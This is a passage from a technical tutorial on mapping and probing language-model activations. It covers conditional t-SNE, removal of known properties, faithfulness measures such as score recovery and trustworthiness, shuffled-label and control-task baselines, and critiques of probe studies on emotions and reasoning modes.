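where k = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. With unlimited data, this quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It suits maps because t-SNE computes its neighbour probabilities from the same kind of Gaussian similarity.

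The best results came from running LEACE first. When this version kept 150 of the 300 GloVe dimensions, a nonlinear network's accuracy fell to 55.9%, and the male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words became indistinguishable on a t-SNE map. But it also removed other information. On the biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced accuracy in predicting gender to 55.9% and accuracy in predicting occupation from 80.0% to 65.5%. An analyst looking for unlabelled structure could easily erase it this way.

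### Discounting labels inside t-SNE

Kang, García García and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional t-SNE*, leave the data intact and change the objective. Ordinary t-SNE matches the neighbour probabilities in the data, pᵢⱼ, to the probabilities on the map, qᵢⱼ. Conditional t-SNE matches pᵢⱼ to an adjusted version of the map probabilities:

- rᵢⱼ = α qᵢⱼ / U if the two points have the same label
- rᵢⱼ = β qᵢⱼ / U if they have different labels

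Here U makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α is greater than β. If S is the share of pairs with matching labels, then αS + β(1 − S) = 1, so the user chooses only one extra setting. The method is ordinary t-SNE when β = 1.

Kang and colleagues suggest β = 0.01, which gives α ≈ 1.99 for two classes of equal size. For the same pᵢⱼ, the qᵢⱼ of a pair with different labels must then be about 200 times that of a pair with matching labels, so its points must be much closer together on the map. The method strengthens the repulsion between points with the same label and weakens it between points with different labels.

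In a demonstration of conditional t-SNE, 1,000 points formed five clusters in four dimensions and four unrelated clusters in two others. Ordinary t-SNE mainly showed the five clusters. Conditional t-SNE showed the other four when given the labels of the first five, and only noise when given both sets of labels.

They also mapped 500,000 Facebook users, each represented by a 128-entry vector computed from the pages and groups the user followed. The t-SNE map mostly grouped people by region. A new map that discounted region showed a cluster of people who had been scattered across the original. To identify what they had in common, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish them from everyone else, and found that they tended to follow pages about horse riding. Another cluster, of people interested in Indian culture, was visible on the original map but easier to see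 on the new one. The dataset had no independent record of users' interests, so these examples show how the method can be used but don't measure its reliability.

Kang and colleagues compared conditional t-SNE with first removing the known factor, using either an adversarial autoencoder or canonical correlation analysis, and then running ordinary t-SNE. They found that the autoencoder was hard to tune and that canonical correlation analysis worked only in some cases. Their comparison predates INLP and LEACE, so it doesn't show whether conditional t-SNE is better than either. They also found no clean way to extend the method to UMAP. UMAP's repulsion can be reweighted, but the link between α and β is lost, so the user must set both.

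### Merging the wrong clusters

Conditional t-SNE can mix points with different labels, as intended, and still produce a false map. In *Revised Conditional t-SNE*, Heiter, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested it on 1,500 points, each with one of two colours and one of three shapes. The colours formed clusters in some dimensions and the shapes in others. With colour discounted, the map should have shown one cluster for each shape, but it placed circles of one colour on top of triangles of the other.

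The cause is that, to save time, the t-SNE program stores only a limited number of nearest neighbours for each point. The limit is three times the perplexity, which came to 90 neighbours here. Each combination of colour and shape had more than 90 points, so all of a point's stored neighbours were the same colour as the point. The program therefore had no information about which orange cluster resembled which blue one. The weak repulsion between colours allowed clusters to overlap, and chance determined which ones did.

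Storing every pair didn't help, because the probabilities between colours were too small to affect the loss. A much higher perplexity matched the correct shapes but blurred the three clusters into two. Heiter and colleagues instead made two changes:

- The program searches separately for the nearest points with the same label and the nearest points with a different label, and keeps equal numbers of both.
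- It applies the weights to the data's probabilities instead of the map's, multiplying pᵢⱼ by β for matching labels and by α for different ones, and then rescales them.

The revised method showed the three correct clusters on the synthetic data. It also ran faster, because the second change leaves t-SNE's gradient formula intact, so existing accelerated programs can run the method.

Three measures are useful for checking the repair. The first is the share of a point's map neighbours that have a different label. For the two colours, this should rise to about 0.48, the level expected from random labels. It can't detect a wrong merger on its own, because overlapping the wrong clusters also mixes the colours. The second measure, the same share computed for shape, does detect a wrong merger, because a correct map keeps the shapes apart. The third compares each point's neighbours on the map with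 its neighbours in the data. It picks data neighbours that include as many points with the same label as the map neighbours do, so that it doesn't penalise the intended mixing.

Results on real data were mixed. In a set of 14,890 pancreas cells, the researchers factored out the sequencing technology, hoping to see cell types. The neighbourhood score was 0.44 for ordinary t-SNE, 0.30 for the original conditional method and 0.24 for the revised one, but the revised method mixed the cell types less. The original method did better here than on the synthetic data because many cells already had neighbours from other technologies. It placed cells without such neighbours almost at random. The revised method can also remove too much, since a very small β erases the neighbour information within each label.

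### Discounting distances instead of labels

Labels are a poor description of properties such as age or birth year. Heiter, Fischer and Vreeken (2021), in *Factoring Out Prior Knowledge from Low-Dimensional Embeddings*, let the analyst describe the known structure as a distance between every pair of points. Their simpler method, CONFETTI, scales both sets of distances to a maximum of 1 and computes

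D′ᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ − ½λZᵢⱼ + λ

for each pair of different points, where D is the distance in the data, Z is the distance according to the known property and λ controls the strength. Pairs that differ in the known property move closer together. The added λ ensures that the results still obey the triangle inequality. If Z is unrelated to the data, the neighbourhoods stay the same on average.

Any embedding method that accepts distances, including UMAP, can use the output of CONFETTI. A companion method, JEDI, instead adds a term to the t-SNE objective that favours maps whose neighbourhoods differ from the known ones. On a set of flower photographs, discounting colour with either method produced maps arranged by the shape and number of petals. On a large set of single cells, CONFETTI with UMAP took 10 minutes and JEDI took 100 hours.

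An analyst could use the difference between two activations' probe scores, |sᵢ − sⱼ|, as Z, which would discount a numerical property without dividing it into classes. The experiments didn't test this. The main risk is choosing too large a λ, which makes activations neighbours because their scores differ.

### Where to remove the property

Removing the probe directions from the activations themselves is the better choice if the analyst also wants to study the cleaned activations. Any probe can test them, any embedding method can map them, and the directions can be removed from new activations without labels. To see how much of the property remains, the analyst needs to test a new linear probe and at least one nonlinear classifier on held-out points. The analyst should also count how many nearest neighbours changed and compare the map with one made after removing random directions.

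Discounting the property inside the objective keeps every dimension of the data and can mix classes that no linear removal would mix. But conditional t-SNE needs a label for every mapped point, and it produces no cleaned activations for a probe to test, so the analyst has to check the map itself. The known labels should mix about as much as random labels would, and no more. The adjusted neighbourhood score should remain high, and a second known property that was not discounted should stay as well separated as on the ordinary map.

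## Testing whether a map keeps what the probe reads

A probe-conditioned map can lose the probe's scores, or it can keep them but distort the rest of the activations' structure. An analyst can measure both failures, and can also check whether a meaningless probe would produce an equally convincing map.

### Splitting the data and placing held-out points

Before fitting anything, the analyst divides the examples into three parts, using the first to train the probe, the second to build the map and help choose its settings, and the third for the final test. All tokens from one text should go into the same part. Otherwise a test token may have a near-copy in the training data, and its correct position on the map would be weak evidence that the map keeps what the probe reads.

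The held-out points then have to go onto the map without their labels, which some methods don't allow.

| Method | Placing a held-out point without its label |
|---|---|
| Score plots, SMDS, the Manifold Probe | Apply the fixed projection |
| Parametric maps | Pass the activation through the trained network |
| UMAP, including stretched and supervised versions | Use the program's transform function, which starts the point among its nearest neighbours and then adjusts its position |
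| t-SNE, with or without stretching | Include the unlabelled activation when building the map, or use a program such as openTSNE that can add points to a finished map |
| Conditional t-SNE, label-conditioned distances | Not possible, because every point needs a label |

### Score recovery

The probe gives each held-out activation a score sᵢ. To find out whether the map has kept the scores, the analyst predicts each one from the k nearest held-out points on the map,

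ŝᵢ = (1/k) Σ sⱼ,

and then computes

R² = 1 − Σ (sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the average score. This is the score recovery, and it needs no labels. A value of 1 means that the map positions predict the scores perfectly. A map unrelated to the scores gets about −1/k, or −0.07 for k = 15, because the average of 15 random scores is a slightly worse guess than the average of all of them. Training points shouldn't serve as neighbours here, since an overfitted probe gives them more extreme scores than it gives new points.

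R² can be high even when a map loses all the differences among scores of the same sign. Suppose that, in the earlier 1,000-dimension example, where the probe is right 97.7% of the time, a map put all the positive scores on one island and all the negative scores on another, and arranged the points within each island at random. A vote among neighbours would match the probe's accuracy exactly, and R² would be about 0.8, because most of the variance in the scores lies between the two classes. The analyst should therefore also compute R² separately for the positive and the negative scores, which here would be about zero for each.

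Measures of spatial autocorrelation are an alternative for continuous ratings. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) reports Moran's I alongside its UMAP maps. This statistic is close to 1 if neighbours have similar values and close to 0 if the values are scattered at random. For ratings of how pleasant a photographed place looked, Moran's I was 0.83 with vectors from the image model CLIP and 0.74 with vectors from another model, ViT. Ratings of arousal (how stimulating a place looked) formed several separate patches on the maps instead of one gradient. Measures based on neighbours can still detect such patches, unlike a measure based on a single direction across the map.

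### Label accuracy and context loss

Label accuracy is the share of held-out points whose label matches a vote among their neighbours on the map. It is best reported with the probe's held-out accuracy, since 85% on the map suggests little loss if the probe gets 86%, but a larger loss if it gets 98%.

Kolpakov and Rivin (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation*, turn this kind of comparison into a single number. They introduce a layout method called DiRe and score maps partly by their "context loss". For the linear version, they train a support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary, on the original data and another on the map. If the accuracies are α_X and α_Y, the loss is

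κ = log min( α_X / α_Y , α_Y / α_X ).

The formula gives zero if the accuracies are equal and a negative number otherwise. A fall from 0.977 to 0.5 gives −0.67. A rise from 0.85 to 1 gives −0.16, the same as a fall from 1 to 0.85, so the formula penalizes added separation as well as lost separation. Kolpakov and Rivin give the example of two interlocking half-moons, which no straight line can separate in the original data. A map that pulls them apart may help a later classifier, but it misrepresents how the two groups are arranged. The same reasoning applies to a supervised map that separates classes a linear probe can't. Kolpakov and Rivin's nearest-neighbour version, log(α_Y / α_X), keeps its sign, so it shows whether the map added or lost separation.

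A sound nonlinear map can fail the linear version of the test. Suppose the activations form four clusters, "yes" and "no" examples of each of two topics, and the probe separates "yes" from "no" perfectly. If UMAP places the clusters at the corners of a square with the two "yes" clusters diagonally opposite, the best straight line is right only 75% of the time and κ is −0.29, even though neighbours still predict every label. As Roy (2021) explains in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction*, well-separated clusters can break the neighbour graph into disconnected pieces, and UMAP's objective then hardly constrains where the pieces go. Poor linear accuracy on the map is therefore a reason to check score recovery before rejecting the map. Linear accuracy still matters when readers will try to judge the property by drawing a line across the picture.

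### Trustworthiness and continuity

A plot of the probe score alone has almost perfect score recovery but shows nothing else. Roy gives an example from breast tumour data of what such a map can miss. A supervised method produced a map that was good only for separating malignant from benign cells, whereas the horizontal axis of a t-SNE map of the same data had a correlation of −0.70 with tumour size. The t-SNE map also showed that large tumours were easier to classify than small ones.

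The second measurement should therefore cover the neighbourhoods in the activations as a whole. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in activation space:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k).

Here n is the number of points, and j runs over the points among the k nearest to i on the map but not in activation space. The rank r(i,j) is 1 for the activation closest to i, 2 for the next, and so on. Continuity penalises missing neighbours. It has the same formula, except that j runs over the points among the k nearest to i in activation space but not on the map, and the ranks come from distances on the map.

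Five points can illustrate the calculation. Let activations A, B and C concern one topic and D and E another. Their probe scores are 0, 2, 2.5, 0.5 and 3.2, and their second coordinate is 0 for the first topic and 10 for the second. The map shows only the scores. With k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 1/15.

| Point | Nearest on map | Its rank in activation space | Penalty | Nearest in activation space | Its rank on map | Penalty |
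|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 3 | 2 | B | 2 | 1 |
| B | C | 1 | 0 | C | 1 | 0 |
| C | B | 1 | 0 | B | 1 | 0 |
| D | A | 2 | 1 | E | 4 | 3 |
| E | C | 2 | 1 | D | 3 | 2 |

The penalties add up to 4 for trustworthiness and 6 for continuity, so T = 1 − 4/15 = 0.73 and the continuity is 1 − 6/15 = 0.60. Continuity is lower because the map puts other points between D and E, which are each other's nearest neighbours.

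Both measures run from 0 to 1, but in a large dataset a random arrangement of points scores about 0.5, so a trustworthiness of 0.73 would be poor for 10,000 activations. An average score can also hide a region where the map is poor. *Channel Charting* (2018), which maps the positions of radio users, gives a formula for the trustworthiness of each point. In the example, this is 0.33 for A, 0.67 for D and E, and 1 for B and C.

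Colouring the map by such values shows readers where not to trust it. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025) built this into *LayerFlow*, a tool that displays PCA and UMAP maps of word vectors from each layer of a language model. They also point out that measures that find neighbours by straight-line distance give low scores to points near another cluster. Their alternative measure finds a point's neighbours by following a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points on the map. It then checks how many of those neighbours belong to the point's cluster in the original space.

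The analyst has to choose which distances to rank in activation space. If the map was made from stretched activations, ranking the stretched distances tests only whether UMAP laid them out well. Ranks from the unstretched distances also reflect the distortion caused by stretching, so they are the ones to report beside the score recovery.

### The trade-off between the two measurements

Favouring the probe makes its scores easier to recover and usually damages the other neighbourhoods. In the 1,000-dimension example, we can calculate this trade-off exactly for the distances that UMAP or t-SNE would receive. The table repeats the earlier figures for same-class neighbours and adds the correlation between stretched and unstretched squared distances over all pairs of activations.

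| Stretch factor γ | Neighbours of the same class | Correlation with unstretched distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 96% | 0.27 |
| Score alone | 97% | 0.01 |

Early increases in γ reduce agreement with the original distances much less than later ones. Raising γ from 10 to 20 gains three percentage points but removes most of the remaining agreement. The correlation barely falls at γ = 5, but this understates how much the neighbourhoods change, because they depend only on the shortest distances. The share of neighbours from the other class falls from 48% to 20%, so at least 28% of the neighbours must have changed.

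On real activations, the analyst can draw a map at each of several values of γ, or of the readout weight β, and plot score recovery against trustworthiness. The best value depends on the map's purpose, but the analyst can discard any map that does worse than another on both measurements. The analyst should choose among the rest using the second part of the data, so that the test on the third part remains fair.

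### When classes are not clusters

Many published measures score a map by how well it separates labelled classes. Examples are the silhouette score and neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's map neighbours that have the same label. These measures assume that each class forms a cluster in the data, but a linear probe doesn't require clusters and can split a single round cloud of activations down the middle. A faithful map would show this as one cloud with a gradient across it, and it would correctly get a low silhouette score.

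A single class can also contain several clusters. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) shows a dataset in which the examples labelled "abnormal" fall into two dense regions on a t-SNE map. The paper treats this as certain proof that the class isn't one cluster in the original space. The map alone can't prove that, because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, but a plot of principal components also showed separate dense regions. A measure that gives higher scores to compact classes would give a map a lower score for showing these separate regions.

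One remedy is to compare how well the classes are separated before and after mapping. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes two measures for this. Label-trustworthiness falls if classes that are well separated in the data overlap on the map, and label-continuity falls if the map separates classes that overlap in the data. For a quiet property, any successful stretch would lower label-continuity, because the original distances barely separate the classes. This drop accurately reflects what stretching does and is not a reason to avoid it.

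van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, test the neighbour graph before the program draws any map. For each point i they define

precision = (weight of i's links to points with its own label) / (weight of all i's links)

recall = L / (L + αM + (1 − α)D).

L is the number of points with i's label that have a link to i, and M is the number that don't. D is the number of points with i's label that i cannot reach even by a chain of links through points with that label. α = 1 requires a direct link to every other point with i's label, while α = 0 requires only a chain.

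These numbers help show whether a failure comes from the distances or the layout. In the unstretched 1,000-dimension example, precision would be about 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from random labels, so a better layout couldn't help. Van der Hoorn and colleagues show the opposite case with measurements of nerve fibres in the brain. On one UMAP map, a class was cut in two by another class, although the divided class had high recall and its points therefore formed one connected group. A second run with the same settings kept the class whole, so the split came from the layout.

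They also examined recordings of human activity with six labels. Class 5 had 97% of its link weight within the class, while classes 3 and 4 shared many links with each other, as did classes 0, 1 and 2. The data seemed to contain about three clusters, and labels from a three-group mixture model gave much higher precision than the original six. A linear probe might still be able to read the six labels, because precision doesn't test linear readability.

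For supervised UMAP, the analyst must compute precision before UMAP applies the labels. By default, UMAP weakens links between points with different labels so much that even randomly assigned labels, with two equally common classes, would give a precision of about 0.99.

### Random directions, seeds and settings

A score recovery of 0.7 is hard to judge without knowing how well the same map recovers other directions. The analyst should compare the probe direction with random directions of similar variance. Random directions chosen without this matching tend to have higher variance than a probe direction, and an ordinary map could recover them better for that reason alone. In the 1,000-dimension example, the 20 high-variance coordinates supply about two-thirds of the variance along a typical random direction.

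For a stretched map, the comparison requires a new map for each random direction, with the same γ. The random scores will probably be about as recoverable as the probe's, since stretching along any direction makes it easier to recover. Other properties of the maps may differ, such as how well they separate the held-out labels. If the labels separate just as well after stretching a random direction, the probe direction didn't produce the separation.

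The layout also depends on its random seed and starting positions. Kolpakov and Rivin ran each method 20 times on a graphics processor for their six smaller datasets. On larger datasets, they reported variation between seeds separately from variation between samples of points, because results that are stable across seeds may not be stable across samples, and vice versa. In one test with 1.3 million mouse brain cells in 20 clusters, they listed each cluster's three nearest clusters and counted how many of these 60 relations the map preserved. DiRe kept 18 with its usual starting layout and 26 with a different one. An analyst who reports one map should therefore say how much the measurements varied across seeds and across values of k, perplexity or the number of neighbours.

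Some tools choose the settings automatically. *MAPLE* (Huang, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) describes one, scDEED, which compares neighbourhoods before and after the layout and tunes UMAP to make them agree. This is safer than choosing the map whose colours look best, because the agreement doesn't depend on the labels.

### Two islands from random labels

The most important comparison is with a map made from shuffled labels. The analyst has to repeat every step that used the labels, including training the probe and building the map from it, and then measure the new map in the same way. Recolouring the finished map with shuffled labels isn't enough, because the probe and the layout would still depend on the real ones.

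Consider 500 activations in general position in 1,000 dimensions, each with a "yes" or "no" label from a coin toss. A perfect linear probe has to satisfy

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, with yᵢ = 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

This is 500 equations in 1,001 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels because the activations are in general position. If the entries of the activations are independent with variance 1, the shortest solution w has a length of about 1, so the training points lie on two parallel planes about 2 units apart. The scores of new activations instead form a single bell curve centred near 0, midway between the planes, with a standard deviation of about 1.

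Before stretching, the gap between the planes adds 4 to a mean squared distance of about 2,000, too little for any map to show. With γ = 10, the gap adds 400, or about 4.5 standard deviations of the squared distance.

| Measurement with γ = 10 | Training points | Held-out points |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | about 50% |
| Neighbours with the same label | nearly 100% | about 50% |
| Appearance when mapped | two islands, one for each label | the two labels mixed throughout |

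A researcher who mapped only the training points would see two clean islands and a probe with perfect accuracy, even though the labels were coin tosses. Score recovery would not expose the problem, because the held-out scores vary along the stretched direction and can be predicted well from the points' positions, even though they have nothing to do with the labels. Score recovery measures whether the map preserves the probe's scores, and only held-out accuracy can show that the probe predicts the label. Regularisation may shrink the islands, but the held-out test is still necessary.

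If T shuffles produce m results at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (m + 1)/(T + 1). Ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.09, so testing at the conventional threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, each with its own probe and map.

### Control tasks

Shuffling labels example by example can be too easy a test for language data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder one, which assigns a random label to each distinct word. If "run" gets label 12, every occurrence of "run" has label 12 in every sentence, including the test sentences. A probe can then do well on held-out data by memorising words. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

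selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. This matters for parametric maps because their networks can also memorise words. A map trained on the control labels could show separate clusters even among held-out tokens, so a map trained on the real labels should be clearly better.

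Low selectivity can come from information in the activations as well as from memorisation by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. Its accuracy on the control task was 74.5%, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on parts of speech. By the usual interpretation, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe itself can learn random labels. This objection is reasonable because a model's activations encode which word it is reading, and in a control task the word determines the label.

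The control labels should keep whatever irrelevant structure the probe might exploit, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the labels' relationship to position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and it was higher for all 50 probes at the main layers.

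*Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks that track a hidden state through a sequence, shuffles the labels of whole sequences for the same reason. On one task, its control probes scored about 24%, the accuracy expected from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%. The accuracy expected from evenly spread random labels would have been the wrong baseline.

### When the map beats the probe

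Sometimes neighbours on the map predict held-out labels better than the probe does. With 500 held-out points and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a small advantage may be chance. A larger advantage usually has one of two causes.

The first is leakage, meaning that the labels of the test points influenced their positions, which can greatly inflate the accuracy of supervised maps. Near-copies of a test example in the training data can have a similar effect, because they help a nearest-neighbour vote more than they help a linear probe. The analyst can check for both problems by placing the test points again without their labels, with all related examples in the same part of the split, and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

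The other possibility is that the map uses nonlinear information. In the small text classifier described earlier, for example, a nonlinear map could separate texts by the country label even though the linear probe couldn't read it. To check, the analyst trains a nonlinear classifier on the full activations and tests it on the same held-out points. If it separates the labels as well as the map does, the information was probably in the activations, and the map shows more than the linear probe can read. If several nonlinear classifiers do much worse, leakage is the more likely explanation, since a map position computed only from an activation can't contain information that the activation lacks.

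### A test on maps of emotions

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, carried out several of these steps on real language models. They asked each model to name the emotion in a large collection of Reddit comments. For the comments the model classified correctly, they kept its activations, averaged over tokens. They then trained a logistic probe for every pair of emotions at every layer and used its test accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. Each point on their maps is a whole emotion, such as joy or anger, with 20 emotions for Gemma-2-9B and 16 for Mistral-7B.

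They tried UMAP with every number of neighbours from 3 to 12 and kept the map with the highest trustworthiness. They then compared it with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). To do this, they rotated and rescaled the map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, then computed the share of the ratings' variance that the fitted map explained. To get a p-value, they repeated the fit 2,000 times with the emotion names shuffled. Because trustworthiness doesn't involve the ratings, choosing the settings this way couldn't favour a match.

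The table gives the number of layers with p below 0.05 for UMAP and for classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), a linear method applied to the same distances.

| Model | Layers | UMAP | MDS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 41 | 36 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 10 | 17 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 34 | 4 |

All the counts are well above chance, although neighbouring layers have similar activations and so aren't independent tests. UMAP did better than MDS on one model and worse on another, so the alignment doesn't depend on a nonlinear map. It doesn't depend on the probes either, since Choi and Weber still found significant alignment across the layers when they replaced the probe accuracies with cosine distances between average activations.

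The details of the UMAP pictures are less reliable. Gemma's average probe accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer, so most of the distances fell in a narrow range. Its rarest emotion had only 101 correctly classified comments, which leaves about 40 test examples for any pair that includes it. At an accuracy of 0.9, that gives a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so many differences between distances may be noise. The distances in Gemma also had about 17 effective dimensions, far more than a flat map can show.

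Shuffling the emotion names tests only whether the overall arrangement matches the ratings. A map with pleasant emotions on one side and unpleasant ones on the other could pass even if its second dimension had nothing to do with arousal. In other studies, arousal ratings matched model representations weakly or inconsistently. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) projected a model's representations of 44,728 words onto two linear axes, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between arousal ratings and the second principal component of 171 emotions in a Gemma model, but the match disappeared from that component when the analysis used only the 45 emotions that had ratings. Choi and Weber's counts of aligned layers are therefore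 better evidence that the maps show valence than that they show arousal.

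## Judging claims that rest on a probe and a map together

A map can pass every test in the previous section and still support a false conclusion. Those tests compare the map with the probe and the probe with the labels, but they can't show whether the labels represent the property the researcher names. Researchers who report a probe's accuracy beside a map often make four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

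| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is readable from the activations | Held-out accuracy well above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels |
| The map shows it faithfully | Score recovery on held-out points, and a measure of how well the map keeps other neighbourhoods |
| The label means what it says | Examples in which the named property and its likely confounds vary separately |
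| The network uses the direction | Interventions along the direction that change the output more than random directions do |

Each claim needs its own evidence. For instance, the least-squares probes decoded birth year from directions that had almost no effect on the model's answers, so their success didn't show that the model used those directions.

### How pictures come to serve as confirmation

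Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Some researchers explored a map for hypotheses and then tested them by other means. Others used the map as an "ad-hoc statistical test", taking visible separation between known groups as proof that the measurements could distinguish them. This was the most common use. In one study, researchers measured honey with an electronic tongue and treated separate clusters on a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify which flower the honey came from. A third group of researchers first checked that known groups separated, then trusted the layout enough to look for new patterns in it.

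A picture used in this way can support a claim but rarely counts against it. Researchers trying to distinguish three species of turmeric reported that PCA had not separated them clearly, left out the plot, and moved on to a supervised method that did separate them. Cashman and colleagues also found that papers usually did not report optional settings such as perplexity, so a reader can't tell whether the printed map was the first one or the best of many.

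They suggest training a classifier instead, since it can use information that a two-dimensional map loses. A linear probe is already such a classifier, and its held-out accuracy tests separability better than the map does. The survey did not cover computer science, so it gives no figure for how often interpretability researchers use maps as confirmation.

### Reasoning modes that were also datasets

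In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction applies a rule, induction generalises from examples, and abduction picks the best explanation. Following common practice, they took the tasks for each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark and labelled every task by its source. They gave 250 tasks of each kind to Qwen3-14B and recorded its activation at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning.

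| Label | Benchmark | Task | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the explanation that links two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the reasoning-mode label with 100% balanced accuracy in cross-validation. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002, and UMAP showed three clean clusters. But each label also names a dataset, and shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the dataset and the reasoning mode. The permutation test therefore shows only that the activations are somehow related to the labels.

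Sahoo and colleagues then ran four checks on the role of format:

1. A probe for the source dataset also reached 100%.
2. A classifier that received only the number of answer options scored 33.3%.
3. On the two benchmarks with four options, the probe for reasoning mode remained nearly perfect.
4. They used ridge regression to predict each activation from its dataset, number of options and response length, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

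They conclude from the last check that format explains the whole separation. That conclusion is too strong, because the regression's inputs included the dataset, which is identical to the label. Predicting the activations from the label and subtracting the result makes the class averages almost exactly equal, and a linear probe has nothing left to use once they are equal, as the discussion of LEACE explained. The same step would reduce a probe for any property to chance, including one that detects a genuine representation of reasoning mode. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove real signal, and leave a version without the dataset variable to future work. They still recommend this kind of residual analysis as a standard control, but if the regression includes a variable identical to the label, every probe will fail, even if the claim behind it is true.

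The other checks are also inconclusive. The first had to match the original result, because both probes had the same labels. In the second, a classifier could get two-thirds of a balanced set right by answering "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four, so a score of 33.3% suggests that it failed to use its input. The third shows that the number of options can't explain the difference between the deductive and inductive tasks, but that difference could still come from their topics and vocabulary or from reasoning mode.

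The study shows that its design can't distinguish reasoning mode from dataset, so the 100% accuracy isn't evidence for separate modes of reasoning. Format is the more plausible explanation, because the benchmarks differ so much on the surface. Proving that format explains the accuracy would require tasks whose format and reasoning mode vary separately.

To test whether the model's behaviour differed by mode, the researchers compared each written answer with a description of each kind of reasoning and assigned it to the most similar one. This matched the intended mode for 42.5% of answers, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They interpret this as the model using largely the same strategy in every mode. With 750 answers, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the agreement is low but probably above chance. It may be low because the model reasons in much the same way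 in every mode, or because similarity to a short description is a poor measure of reasoning.

The causal experiment added the difference between two class averages to the activations while the model retried tasks it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well as the class-difference direction, which gives p = 0.286. The experiment used at most 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to little more than one task. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it only weakly supports the claim that the direction has no causal role.

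### Why agreement between the probe and the map adds so little

Suppose m is the reasoning mode and f the format of a task, each either 0 or 1, and that the activation is

h = m u + f v + noise,

where u and v are the directions that represent them. If every task with m = 1 also has f = 1, and every task with m = 0 has f = 0, this becomes

h = m (u + v) + noise.

The activations now depend only on the sum u + v. The network might represent both properties, or u might be zero and v correspondingly larger. The activations are the same in both cases, so the probe's accuracy, the distances between points and every possible map are the same too.

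We can express the value of the map as a change in the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(clusters | the probe reads reasoning) / P(clusters | the probe reads format).

Once the probe has separated the labels perfectly, three clusters on the map are about as likely under either explanation, so the map barely changes the odds. Other measurements of the same activations have the same limitation. Sahoo and colleagues also found that the three groups hardly overlapped and had different numbers of effective dimensions, but differences between the three datasets could produce both results without any difference in reasoning.

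Independent evidence has to come from different examples. Tasks with m = 1 and f = 0 would separate u from v, and a probe that relies only on format would misclassify them. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which all three kinds of reasoning share a format, or probes for subtypes within one dataset.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

A confound can distort a probe's scores without matching the label perfectly. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example with a target property T and an unwanted property N, each 0 or 1. The score s = T ranks every positive example above every negative one. So does s = T + 0.5N, since its positives score at least 1 and its negatives at most 0.5. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N changes and T doesn't.

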